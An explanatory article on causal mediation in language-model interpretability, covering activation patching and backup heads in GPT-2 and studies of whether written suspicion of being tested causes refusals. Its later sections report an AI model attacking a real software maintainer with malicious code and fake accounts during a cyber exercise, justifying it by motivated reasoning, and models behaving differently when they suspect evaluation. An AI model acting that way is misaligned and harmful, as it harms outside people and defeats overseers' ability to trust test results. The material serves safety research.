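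She recovers 14 heads when she ranks them by the pure indirect effect. She now finds L9H6 and all but one of the backups, but loses L8H6, every Duplicate Token and Previous Token head, and three of the four Induction heads. The lost heads prepare information for other heads to use, so restoring one of them alone does almost nothing. Both measures rank the Negative Name Movers last because they harm performance. A researcher who ranked heads by the absolute size of the effect would find them easily.

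The score of 19 to 14 is only weak evidence in favour of the total effect. Wang and colleagues found the circuit by inserting values from three-name prompts into clean runs, which is the corrupting direction, so their reference list is already biased towards heads that patching in that direction picks out. The averages also hide a lot of variation across prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads, the pure effect's standard deviation is larger than its mean.

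### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads by accident. To check that they had not missed any Name Movers, they removed all three at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads were now writing "Mary" to the output. The researchers suggested that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, had made the model robust to missing parts.

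Later work found similar behaviour elsewhere. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), knocking out one attention layer during factual recall increased the effect of another. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda observed compensation across several model families, but it was partial, varied greatly between prompts, and sometimes overshot.

Compensation makes single-head scores a poor guide to what a group of heads does. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the three Name Movers lowers the logit difference of 2.57 by 0.28. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the individual effects would predict. The paper also proves that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant head on every score computed for single components of the intact model.

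To fix this, they measure each head's effect twice, with the Name Movers present and with them removed, and rank heads by the increase. This ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model did so 67% of the time.

But some of the published backups don't seem to be backups. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted all the Name Movers, three of the four backups that most resemble them had about the same effect as before. The effect of L10H2 grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and L11H2 went from harming the task by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. Some heads may have been misclassified because Wang and colleagues chose the eight heads with the largest direct effect after the knockout, not those whose effect had grown the most, so a head that always helps a little could qualify.

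What a backup does is also disputed. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that some components always oppose an upstream component, in proportion to its signal, so removing the signal ends their opposition rather than switching anything on. They varied the signal in steps and found that most of the components they examined responded almost linearly. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that they could test fit this pattern, and all seven opposed the upstream component.

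This could account for much of the apparent self-repair, but constant cancellation cannot by itself explain the gap between L9H9's pure and total effects. If other heads cancelled the same fraction of its signal in both prompts, they would shrink both effects equally. For the gap to arise, the cancellation must differ between prompts, as it would if the Negative Name Movers can suppress "Mary" only when they can attend to "Mary" in the prompt.

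### Removing 26 heads or all 144

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also corrupted whole groups of heads in clean runs. Corrupting the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by about 4.75, but corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. On 860 of the 1,000 individual prompts, corrupting all the heads lowered it less than corrupting the 26.

The other 118 heads explain the result. Corrupting them alone costs 1.44, so they help the model when the circuit is intact. If the effects of the two groups simply added up, corrupting all the heads would cost 6.19. The actual cost is lower because of an interaction of −2.52:

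4.75 + 1.44 − 2.52 ≈ 3.68

The figures do not match exactly because of rounding. After the circuit is removed, corrupting the other 118 heads raises the logit difference by 1.08, so in that state those heads must have been pushing the model towards the wrong name.

This −2.52 is an interaction between two groups of mediators, whereas the mediated interaction is between a head and the prompt. No single head's score includes the −2.52. An interaction between mediators can also have the opposite sign. In the date-range task, corrupting one block of GPT-2 small lowers performance by 0.374 and corrupting another lowers it by 0.517, but corrupting both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. Each block partly compensates when only the other is corrupted, so their individual scores understate their combined effect.

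The preschool studies had a similar difficulty dividing Perry's effect among several skills. Heckman and colleagues could not remove a skill from a child to measure the effect of the others, whereas an experimenter can test any group of heads in GPT-2. But the 144 heads form about 2 × 10⁴³ different groups, too many to test them all.

### Is the residual stream a recanting witness?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues motivate their analysis with the recanting witness, the kind of variable that made natural effects impossible to identify in the Perry example, where motivation had to take two values at once. The residual stream does fit this description, because its content just below L9H9 determines what the head writes and also reaches the later layers without passing through the head. For the pure indirect effect, the head must receive the clean version of that content while the later layers receive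 the corrupted version.

But in a network, the experimenter can run both prompts and save the head's output from each. She can then run all four combinations of prompt and head output, so nothing is missing from the data.

The paper's own proof supports this by showing that restoring a head gives exactly the effect along the path through that head, with every route around it blocked. Ordinary experiments can't identify that effect when there is a recanting witness.

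Interaction arises when the prompt changes both the head and its surroundings and the later layers combine the two nonlinearly. The recanting witness does not explain it. The tutoring example had 5 points of mediated interaction without any such variable, and a network with linear later layers has routes around every head but no interaction.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues' claim that interaction has been present in every activation patching study also seems too strong. By their own result, a study that restores components, as Vig and colleagues' did, measures the pure effect. The warning applies to studies that corrupt components, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe as the current default.

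So the problem is no longer missing data. The researcher has to decide which quantity answers her question.

| Question | Experiment | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| How much worse would the model do without this head? | Corrupt the head in a clean run | Total indirect effect |
| Can this head's output produce the answer without help from the rest of the clean run? | Restore the head in a corrupted run | Pure indirect effect |
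| How much does the head's effect depend on the rest of the model? | Do both and subtract | Mediated interaction |
| How much worse would the model do without these heads? | Corrupt them together in a clean run | Joint effect of the group |

For example, an engineer who wants to remove a behaviour by deleting one head needs the total effect. If she relied on the pure effect, she would delete L9H9, and the model would still name Mary. The word "pure" can misleadingly suggest a property of the head alone. L9H9's pure effect of 2.575 is its effect in one unusual setting, where the rest of the model is processing a sentence about other people.

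### Changing two heads at once

Researchers often reuse a head's measured effect when they explain the rest of a circuit. Suppose corrupting a Name Mover changes the logit difference by 0.5. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that patching one head at a time is generally not enough to determine whether that effect would be the same after an upstream S-Inhibition head had changed.

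Summarise the upstream head's output as a number a and the downstream head's as b, and suppose that b normally follows a along the line b = ma + c. If the experimenter patches the upstream head, the downstream head recomputes and the pair stays on that line. If she patches the downstream head, a stays at its clean value a₀. Her experiments therefore reach only two lines, and the term

(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

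is zero on both. She can add any multiple of it to her account of the circuit and still fit every measurement. But the two accounts will disagree once both heads change. The two calculus courses with identical data had the same problem.

The number of such hidden terms grows with the number of heads. A cubic formula in two variables has 10 coefficients, and single patches along straight lines can fix at most 7 independent combinations of them, leaving 30% undetermined. With five heads, there are 56 coefficients and single patches fix 16, leaving 71.4% undetermined.

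Trained networks do not follow exact lines, so their single patches carry some information about these terms, though it is often weak. Kadu and colleagues examined 185 runs in GPT-2 small and two larger Qwen models. In 171 of them, the interaction predicted from the link between the two sites was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when they patched both sites together.

They therefore propose measuring it directly. Let Y(u, v) be the logit difference with the upstream head's output set to u and the downstream head's set to v, and let 0 stand for a head's clean output. The four-point contrast is

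Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0).

This has the same form as the mediated interaction, with an upstream head in place of the prompt. It is zero if changing the upstream head does not alter the downstream head's effect. Ordinary patching does not supply Y(u, v) or Y(u, 0), so the test needs two more runs for each pair of values.

Kadu and colleagues applied it to the four S-Inhibition heads and three Name Movers of the indirect-object circuit. In the median case, changing the S-Inhibition head altered the Name Mover's effect by 2.62% of its typical size, or about 0.007 logits, measured as a root mean square over 256 pairs of values. The largest change in a typical case was 17.4%.

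They then preregistered a replication on 24 new prompts from eight sentence templates. The contrast met both criteria for being small in all eight templates. One criterion required it to stay below 1% of the full range of the Name Mover's effect, which was a fairly loose limit because that range was about 6.5 times the typical effect in the first experiment.

The authors still call the finding exploratory. They chose the original analysis after seeing the data, and a planned comparison with control heads, which have no known role in the task, was inconclusive. Most of the control contrasts were too small to distinguish reliably from rounding error.

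The 2.62% change is compatible with the large interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found, because the two experiments hold different things fixed. L9H9's effect falls from 2.575 to 0.294 when everything around it switches from the corrupted to the clean prompt. In the four-point test, one upstream head changes and the rest of the prompt stays clean.

The test also forces the Name Mover's output to a chosen value. In the published circuit, S-Inhibition heads work mainly by changing where the Name Movers attend, which changes what they write. Forcing the output blocks this effect, so the result shows only that the later layers combine two given outputs almost additively. Kadu and colleagues state that they did not test whether S-Inhibition changes what the Name Mover writes.

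When downstream heads are free to respond, the changes can be much larger. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that corrupting the S-Inhibition head L8H6 halved the harm done by the Negative Name Mover L10H7, from 1.25 to 0.62. The 2.62% figure covers only how later layers combine the heads' outputs, so predicting how an upstream change affects a circuit also requires knowing how the downstream head's output changes.

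A model fitted to single patches is not a reliable substitute for the extra runs. Kadu and colleagues fitted a cubic formula to their single-head data and used it to predict the four-point contrasts. The formula's typical error was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for guessing zero every time.

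## Written suspicion of a test and refusal of harmful requests

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives researchers a mediator made of ordinary sentences. Researchers can read, count or delete these sentences, or insert their own, without knowing which heads or layers produced them. Safety researchers have worried most about remarks that the user may be testing the model. Models refuse harmful requests more often in rollouts that contain such a remark. If the suspicion causes the refusals, safety tests overstate how often the model will refuse harmful requests from people who are not testing it.

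The written suspicion is the mediator and refusal is the outcome. The treatment is whatever arouses the suspicion, such as a prompt that looks like a benchmark question.

### Rollouts with and without the remark

Aranguri and Bloom (2026), of the interpretability company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, a government research body), measured the association between written suspicion of a test and refusal in *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*. They ran open-weight models on about 19 benchmarks and used another language model to flag reasoning in which a model considered whether it was being tested. About 3 to 6% of rollouts contained such a remark, and in these the models refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often than in the rest.

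Some of that gap could come from differences between the prompts. A blatant request for a bomb recipe looks like something a tester would write, and models usually refuse it anyway. Suppose a benchmark has one blatant and one subtle prompt, with 100 rollouts each, and the remark has no effect on whether the model refuses either one.

| Prompt | Rollouts with the remark | Refusal with it | Refusal without it |
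|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 40 | 90% | 90% |
| Subtle | 5 | 30% | 30% |
| Both together | 45 | 83% | 53% |

The pooled figures show a gap of 30 points that neither prompt shows by itself.

Comparing rollouts of the same prompt removes this problem, because the topic and wording are identical. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) shows how much this can matter. They ran Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, 500 times on each of 52 harmful requests from the FORTRESS benchmark. The model refused in 63.3% of rollouts with a remark and 36.3% of those without one, a gap of 27 points. When every prompt counts equally, the averages are 60.9% and 40.1%, a gap of 21 points.

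The remark still may not have caused the remaining gap. Rollouts of one prompt differ in their randomly sampled tokens, including those in every sentence before the remark. A rollout that begins by noting that explosives are illegal is probably more likely both to mention a test and to refuse. The early sentences then confound the comparison, as diligence did in the calculus course. Because the prompt also influences these sentences, they are post-treatment confounders. The comparison also provides no information about prompts that always or never arouse suspicion.

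Unlike diligence, the early sentences are on record. A researcher can keep them fixed, change only the remark, and let the model continue.

### Inserting and deleting the remark

Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (May 2026) did this with eight open-weight reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3-32B. They used four benchmarks of 500 items each. One rated the harmfulness of answers to harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 4, and another had the models choose between aligned and misaligned actions in situations where misbehaving would be useful. The other two covered moral dilemmas and political statements.

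They made three comparisons, always within the same prompt:

- Natural. They ran each model ten times per prompt, split the rollouts by whether the reasoning mentioned a test, and took the majority answer in each group.
- Injection. They took reasoning without a remark, inserted one either at the very start or about a third of the way in, and had the model continue from there. In the control condition, the inserted sentence was also a comment by the model on its own thinking, but did not concern evaluation.
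- Removal. They cut the reasoning just before the first remark and resampled until the model finished its reasoning without one, for up to 20 attempts. In the control condition, they cut just after the remark and resampled from there.

The controls matter because inserting a sentence could change a model's answer regardless of the sentence's content, and resampling alone produces some variation.

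Knecht and colleagues measured the difference between the distributions of answers with Cohen's ω, where 0.1 is conventionally a small effect and 0.3 a medium one. With the usual formula, a shift from 50% to 53% on a yes-or-no question gives an ω of 0.06.

| Comparison | Effect, pooled across models |
|---|---|
| Natural | At most 3.7 percentage points (ω up to 0.31), mainly on safety |
| Injection a third of the way in | ω at most 0.06 on every benchmark |
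| Injection at the start | 11.3 points towards noncommittal political answers (ω = 0.27) |
| Removal | ω at most 0.12 |

On the political benchmark, the same kind of injection a third of the way in had an ω of only 0.01. The alignment benchmark stayed flat for every model in every condition.

These results are good evidence against assuming that a model which mentions a test must be adjusting its answer to it. They are weaker evidence that the effect is small everywhere. Pooling hides some large shifts, because the models' answers moved in different directions. GPT-OSS-120b moved 26.1 points towards left-leaning answers on the political benchmark, while the other models that moved became noncommittal. The majority vote in the natural comparison can also hide a change. If refusal rose from 60% to 90%, most responses would be refusals in both groups, and the prompt would count as unchanged.

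The finding is also limited because the models already behaved well on the safety and alignment benchmarks, which contained no jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around a model's safeguards). A model that refuses 97% of requests can improve by only 3 percentage points. This may explain an apparent contradiction in the literature. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) contrasts Knecht and colleagues' finding with that of Aranguri and Bloom, who reported that written awareness caused more refusals in Kimi K2.5. Kimi was also one of Knecht and colleagues' eight models, and its safety results barely changed. But Aranguri and Bloom's result comes from FORTRESS, whose adversarial requests leave more room for change. The same review cites a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues in which reasoning about being evaluated reduced covert misbehaviour.

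### Whether the remark follows the decision

Knecht and colleagues suggest that models settle on an answer early and mention the test afterwards. A sentence inserted at the start can still influence the answer, but one inserted a third of the way in comes too late. If they are right, mentioning the test reflects the answer rather than causing it.

Another possibility, which they acknowledge, is that the model may recognise the test without writing that it has, and this unwritten awareness may affect the answer. Deleting the remark would then change little, because the awareness would still be in the activations. Inserting a remark would also change little if the model had already recognised the test, or if a single sentence was not enough to persuade it. An insertion at the start would have more effect under either account, because all of the reasoning comes after it.

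The two accounts can also both be true. If a model recognises a test while reading the prompt, and this leads it both to refuse and to mention the test, then the decision comes before the remark and the awareness still causes the refusal. The awareness would be the mediator, and the remark would be one of its effects. An experiment on the remark could correctly find that it has no effect on refusal, but a researcher would be wrong to conclude that awareness has no effect.

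Models tend to restore a deleted remark. Knecht and colleagues needed several attempts to remove it for most models and often reached the limit of 20. Zhuang and Aranguri deleted the remark from rollouts of Qwen3-32B on 44 prompts and found that 66% of the continuations soon included a similar one, more than half of them in the next sentence. This suggests that the prompt and the earlier reasoning had already determined the suspicion.

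It also makes removal hard to interpret. The table shows refusal rates for the continuations, grouped by whether the original remark suspected a test of the model's capabilities or its safety. The first two rows pool figures from Zhuang and Aranguri's appendix.

| Continuations | Capability test | Safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Remark kept | 45.5% | 74.6% |
| Remark deleted, all continuations | 45.7% | 73.5% |
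| Remark deleted, only those without a new remark | 32.9% | 67.2% |

Comparing the first two rows gives the effect of the deletion, which is about zero in one case and 1 point in the other. But suspicion reappeared in most continuations, so the deletion hardly changed the mediator. In the last row the suspicion is absent, and refusal is 13 and 7 points lower. However, those continuations are a selected group, and whatever kept the model from expressing suspicion again may also have made it less likely to refuse. A college that requires extra study has the same problem if it counts only the students who complied. Zhuang and Aranguri therefore decline to draw a causal conclusion.

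Deleting a remark can serve as an instrument, like the preschool lottery. Dividing the deletion's effect by the share of continuations that stayed free of new remarks gives roughly 0 points for suspicion of a capability test and 4 for suspicion of a safety test. This calculation assumes that deleting a remark has an effect only if no other remark replaces it. Knecht and colleagues' procedure, which resamples until no remark appears, corresponds to the last row of the table. If selection worked in the same direction in their models, it made removal look more effective than it was. They still found little effect, so it seems credible that the words themselves have only a small effect.

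Awareness of a test can affect a model's behaviour without appearing in its written reasoning. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, studied models trained to use Python type hints (notes in code about the kind of data a variable holds) more often when a task looks like an evaluation. Resampling the reasoning removed every remark about being tested that they could detect, but the gap in type hints between test-like and ordinary tasks remained. It was 7.0% in a Nemotron model and 65.3% in a smaller Qwen3.5 model. Because these models were deliberately trained to behave this way, the experiment does not show how often unwritten awareness affects other models.

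Changing the prompt can affect both kinds of awareness at once. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, added a note to each prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation. For almost all the models, written awareness rose and bias fell. Because the researchers assigned the note, it caused both changes, but the written remarks may have played no part in reducing the bias. The study also found somewhat less bias in rollouts with such remarks than in those without, which is again the natural comparison. Jonnalagadda (2026), in a draft report on 32,170 rollouts, asks whether written awareness mediates the effect of such framing. The framing predicted changes in refusal more reliably than the text did, although these results are correlational.

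A researcher could find out when the model decides whether to refuse by sampling many continuations after each sentence of one rollout and measuring the refusal rate. If the rate reached its final level before the remark about being tested appeared, the remark would have followed the decision. Finding out whether unwritten awareness drove that decision requires changing the activations, as with the neuron interventions in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026).

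### What an inserted sentence estimates

Injecting a stock sentence at a chosen point in reasoning that had no such remark gives an estimate closer to an interventional effect than to a natural indirect effect. In an interventional effect, the mediator is assigned without regard to what each case would have done, and the injection result likewise averages over many rollouts that would never have produced a remark. Estimating a natural indirect effect would require giving each rollout the remark it would have produced under the other prompt, in its own words and at its own point in the reasoning.

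Suppose making a prompt look like a benchmark question raises the share of rollouts with a remark from 5% to 25%, and inserting a remark into every rollout raises the refusal rate by 10 percentage points on average. The interventional indirect effect is the increase in the refusal rate if the extra remarks fell on rollouts at random, which is 0.20 × 10 = 2 percentage points.

The natural indirect effect depends on which rollouts acquire the remark. The remark might raise refusal by 40 points in the 20% that would acquire it, because those are the borderline cases, and by 2.5 points in the others. The average effect would still be 10 points, but the natural indirect effect would be 0.20 × 40 = 8 points. Alternatively, refusal may already be settled in that 20% by the time the remark appears, as Knecht and colleagues suspect. The natural indirect effect would then be zero, even if injecting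 the remark elsewhere had a large effect.

Removing the remark comes closer to the natural effect, because it starts from rollouts in which the model wrote the remark itself. But the replacement is a random continuation, and no one can say whether the same rollout would have contained it under another prompt. A different prompt changes the probabilities of every token, so "the same rollout" under two prompts has no clear meaning unless the researcher specifies how the random draws carry over from one prompt to the other.

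An inserted remark may also have a different effect from one the model generates, just as hours that a parent enforces may have a different effect from hours that a pupil chooses. Zhuang and Aranguri tested 11 specific remarks and a generic one by inserting them into rollouts of Qwen3-32B that had contained no such remarks. The remark that the user might be testing the model's "ability to refuse" raised refusal most, yet the model repeated that phrase in only 5 of its continuations. The remark with the phrase "my boundaries" had much less effect on refusal, although the model repeated that phrase in 500 continuations. Zhuang and Aranguri concede that the "ability to refuse" remark is an obvious nudge to refuse, so some of its effect may come from the word "refuse" and have little to do with suspicion.

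### Suspecting a capability test or a safety test

The same study distinguishes two kinds of suspicion. In some rollouts, the model's reasoning suggests that the user is testing what the model can do, such as follow complicated formatting instructions. In others, it suggests that the user is testing what the model will agree to do. The table gives refusal rates on the 55 FORTRESS prompts that aroused the most suspicion.

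| Suspicion in the reasoning | Share of rollouts | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1% | 34.7% |
| Capability test | 10.4% | 42.6% |
| Safety test | 10.9% | 79.8% |
| Both | 7.2% | 54.1% |
| Unspecified test | 4.0% | 77.2% |

The model complies more in rollouts with written suspicion of a capability test than in other suspicious rollouts, but it still refuses more than in rollouts with no suspicion. Zhuang and Aranguri's description of the two kinds of suspicion as having opposite relationships with refusal is therefore true only when the comparison is with suspicion in general.

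The injections gave the same order. After the generic remark "the user might be testing me", the model refused 58.7% of the time. A remark about its ability to follow complex instructions lowered this to 48.8%, and the remark about its ability to refuse raised it to 70.7%. Ten of the 11 remarks moved the refusal rate in the expected direction. The exception was a remark about whether the model "can generate such content", which was meant to suggest a capability test but increased refusal by 3 points. The paper's text sometimes calls these shifts changes in compliance, but its table shows changes in refusal.

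This is sound evidence that the kind of suspicion matters, at least in this model. Much of the difference comes from a few requests. Removing the 21 most influential prompts reduces the gap between the two extreme remarks from 21.9 points to 4.6. The experiment is weaker evidence about the effect of suspicion itself, because it has no control with a neutral sentence. Refusals rose from 42.3% in the original rollouts to 58.7%, but some of that rise may be due to the interruption. Qwen3-32B may also be unusually sensitive, since it accounted for most of the safety effect that Knecht and colleagues found, but Zhuang and Aranguri saw similar trends in a second model, OLMo-3-32B-Think.

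A single label for "evaluation awareness" therefore combines two mediators, and its apparent effect depends on the mixture. In the table, refusal is 8 points higher when the model suspects a capability test than when it suspects no test, and 45 points higher when it suspects a safety test. If three-quarters of the suspicious rollouts suspect a safety test and the rest a capability test, the average difference is 36 points. If the proportions are reversed, it is 17 points, even though the amount of suspicion is the same. Developers who report only how far they have reduced evaluation awareness therefore leave out information needed to predict how refusals will change.

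### The cyber-testing incident

In July 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos 5, a model from Anthropic, on a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and AISI ran it with its cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of the 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. In its reasoning, the model described the people involved as "personas" in the exercise.

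AISI then built 100 simulated exercises to see how often models would attack an outside party in this way. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for eight models.

| Model | Runs that tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
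| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. Later Anthropic models did so much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the fall in attacks to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or awareness of the test explains the fall.

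The treatment in this comparison is a new version of the model, which changes many things at once. New training may have made the later models unwilling to attack anyone, whether or not they suspect a test. Or they may have become better at recognising tests and behave well when they recognise one. More careful reasoning could also produce both changes, by leading a model to ask what the exercise is for and whether its target is in scope. Each of these would produce fewer attacks and more suspicion, so we cannot distinguish between them from the pattern across models.

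Mythos 5.1 attempted to deliver malicious code in one of 300 runs (0.3%). Suppose it mentioned an alignment test in 90% of its runs and the one attack occurred among the other 30. The attack rate without written suspicion would then be about 3%, still far below Mythos 5's 60%. Written suspicion could account for the whole fall from 60% to 0.3% only if nearly every run contained it. Otherwise something else must have prevented attacks in the remaining runs, perhaps better alignment or unwritten awareness. However, a model may mention a test only when it gets close to attacking, so the runs without a remark may include many in which it gave up early.

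As with refusals, the kind of suspicion matters. A model has a reason to behave well if it suspects an alignment test, but a reason to carry on with an attack if it believes the target is simulated. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated, which was correct. It attempted an attack in about a third of runs. Counting both beliefs as awareness of a test would obscure any relationship between either belief and attacks.

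Another experiment bears on whether the stated belief affected the model's behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 was continuing from, indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. When asked directly, the model increasingly answered that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

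A mistaken belief that the maintainer was simulated seems unlikely to have been a necessary cause of the attack. The direct questions came in separate runs, so the model may still have reasoned its way to that belief during the task. Järviniemi and colleagues think it did, and call this "motivated reasoning". They identified 15 kinds of invalid justification in the models' answers, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, for example, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. In this case, too, the model seems to have made its decision before writing the justification.

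The experiment also gives a reason for caution about the newer models. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 almost never attempted an attack in the 100 simulated exercises, but they frequently continued one that was already under way, even in situations where they said when asked that it would harm a real person. Only Opus 5.5 never did. Based on its transcripts, Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it was aware that it might be in an alignment test.

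Researchers could test this by removing the suspicion from Opus 5.5's reasoning and running the exercises again. If attacks became common, suspicion would have been preventing them. If they stayed rare, the model might be better aligned, or it might still recognise the test without writing that down.

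## Internal awareness of a test: one intervention, several routes to refusal

A model can recognise a test without writing this down, so some researchers try to suppress its awareness by altering its activations. If the model then behaves worse, they infer that awareness had been making it behave well. This follows only if the intervention affects behaviour through awareness alone.

### Two steering studies

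Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, gave harmful requests to three open-weight reasoning models and used another language model to mark passages of reasoning that mentioned a possible test. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to distinguish these passages from others. They then edited the models' weights to strengthen or weaken the direction the probe found. Weakening it reduced the rate of written test awareness on a standard set of harmful requests from 7–23% to zero.

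The table shows how often the models carried out harmful tasks with a software tool, such as forging a transcript from Stanford University.

| Model | Unedited | Awareness weakened | Awareness strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | 12.0% | 9.4% | 27.5% |

Qwen3-32B became much less safe when its awareness of the test was weaker, as safety researchers had feared. The other two models became slightly safer when awareness was weaker and much less safe when it was stronger. The abstract of the study's final version, *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, describes effects that vary in both direction and size.

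The models may have suspected different kinds of test. Zhuang and Aranguri found that models complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often in rollouts where they suspected a capability test than in those where they suspected a safety test, under every steering condition they tried. The edits also changed how often the models treated a request as a fictional exercise, which gives a model less reason to refuse. An edit could therefore reduce awareness by the same amount in two models but affect refusal differently.

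Damage to the model could also explain the results for QwQ-32B. Abdelnabi and Salem counted a task as carried out if the output contained a non-empty tool call, so an edit that made the model worse at using tools would look like an improvement in safety. They also allowed edits meant to weaken awareness to be up to five times as strong as those meant to strengthen it.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a similar experiment on 100 invented scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it might be in a test more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. The researchers chose 14 directions that might represent awareness. Ten came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into features that each tend to respond to one theme, such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of short prompts,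 such as one describing a fictional scenario and one describing a real one.

Subtracting any of the 14 directions reduced written awareness of the test. The rate of misaligned actions rose to 8–9% for the most effective directions and stayed between 0 and 5% for most of the others. Ten random features of the same strength as the chosen features produced no misaligned actions.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, stated the usual inference in his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025). He said that this pattern is what one would expect if the model's behaviour depended on the features that Anthropic suppressed, but added that questions about causality remained.

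The random features are good evidence that the misbehaviour did not come from merely disturbing the model. They are a weaker control for the four directions from prompt pairs, because Anthropic did not scale those directions to the same strength. The effect was limited to some scenarios. Misaligned actions rose from zero to a few percent in 50 tests of research sabotage and stayed at zero in tests involving financial crimes. Even the worst result was below the older Claude Sonnet 4's rate of about 11%. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) that the model shows much more written awareness of being tested than earlier models, but with only modest effects on behaviour.

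### Directions with more than one effect

These studies use steering as an instrument for awareness, much as education researchers used the preschool lottery as an instrument for early mathematics. Anthropic notes that its steering may also affect behaviour in ways that don't involve awareness, because one of its vectors could be the average of a direction for awareness and one for ethical behaviour. It considers this unlikely, since the prompt pairs do not mention good or bad conduct and the features do not seem to concern ethics.

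This is only partly reassuring, because a direction can have effects that its label does not suggest. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* that vectors for traits unrelated to refusal changed how often jailbreaks succeeded, roughly in line with their overlap with a refusal direction.

A direction built from two sets of examples can pick up any difference between them. In Abdelnabi and Salem's data, Qwen3-32B complied with 14.5% of the requests that aroused suspicion and 46.1% of those that did not, so the probe may have learned partly to detect refusal. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes this problem in a logic task. Whether the models answered correctly coincided almost perfectly with which of two labels they gave, so a vector meant to capture correct reasoning mostly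 captured a preference for one label.

Anthropic's results suggest that written awareness is not the only route to refusal. All 14 directions reduced written awareness, but only some increased misbehaviour. Anthropic suggests that some directions may affect whether the model recognises a test, while others may affect only whether it writes about it. It is equally possible that the directions that increased misbehaviour changed something else.

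An experiment on Kimi K2.5 separates the two effects more clearly. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that only one of four steering methods copied from Anthropic's system cards worked on this model, and it changed awareness and harmfulness together. A new method could raise or lower awareness, and it reduced harm in both cases. Awareness alone could explain this only if both more and less of it made the model safer.

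Even a real effect of awareness could have several explanations. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) found that probing and steering could not distinguish a model that hides its goals from one that behaves the way it thinks researchers want.

### From directions to neurons

In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the routes in QwQ-32B. They worked with neurons in the second block of each layer. The model has about 1.77 million of these neurons, and the block multiplies each one's activation by a fixed list of weights and adds the result to the residual stream.

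They selected neurons and intervened on them as follows.

1. They ran the model five times on each of 176 harmful tasks and had another language model mark the sentences that suspected a test.
2. Within the rollouts that contained such a sentence, they compared each neuron's average activation on those sentences with its average on the rest of the reasoning, and divided the difference by the standard deviation.
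3. They ranked the neurons by the absolute size of the result and took the top 1,000 to 30,000.
4. They fixed each selected neuron at its average for the unsuspicious text, from the start of the prompt to the end of the answer.

As a control, they fixed the same number of randomly chosen neurons in each layer, excluding the top 50,000 in the ranking.

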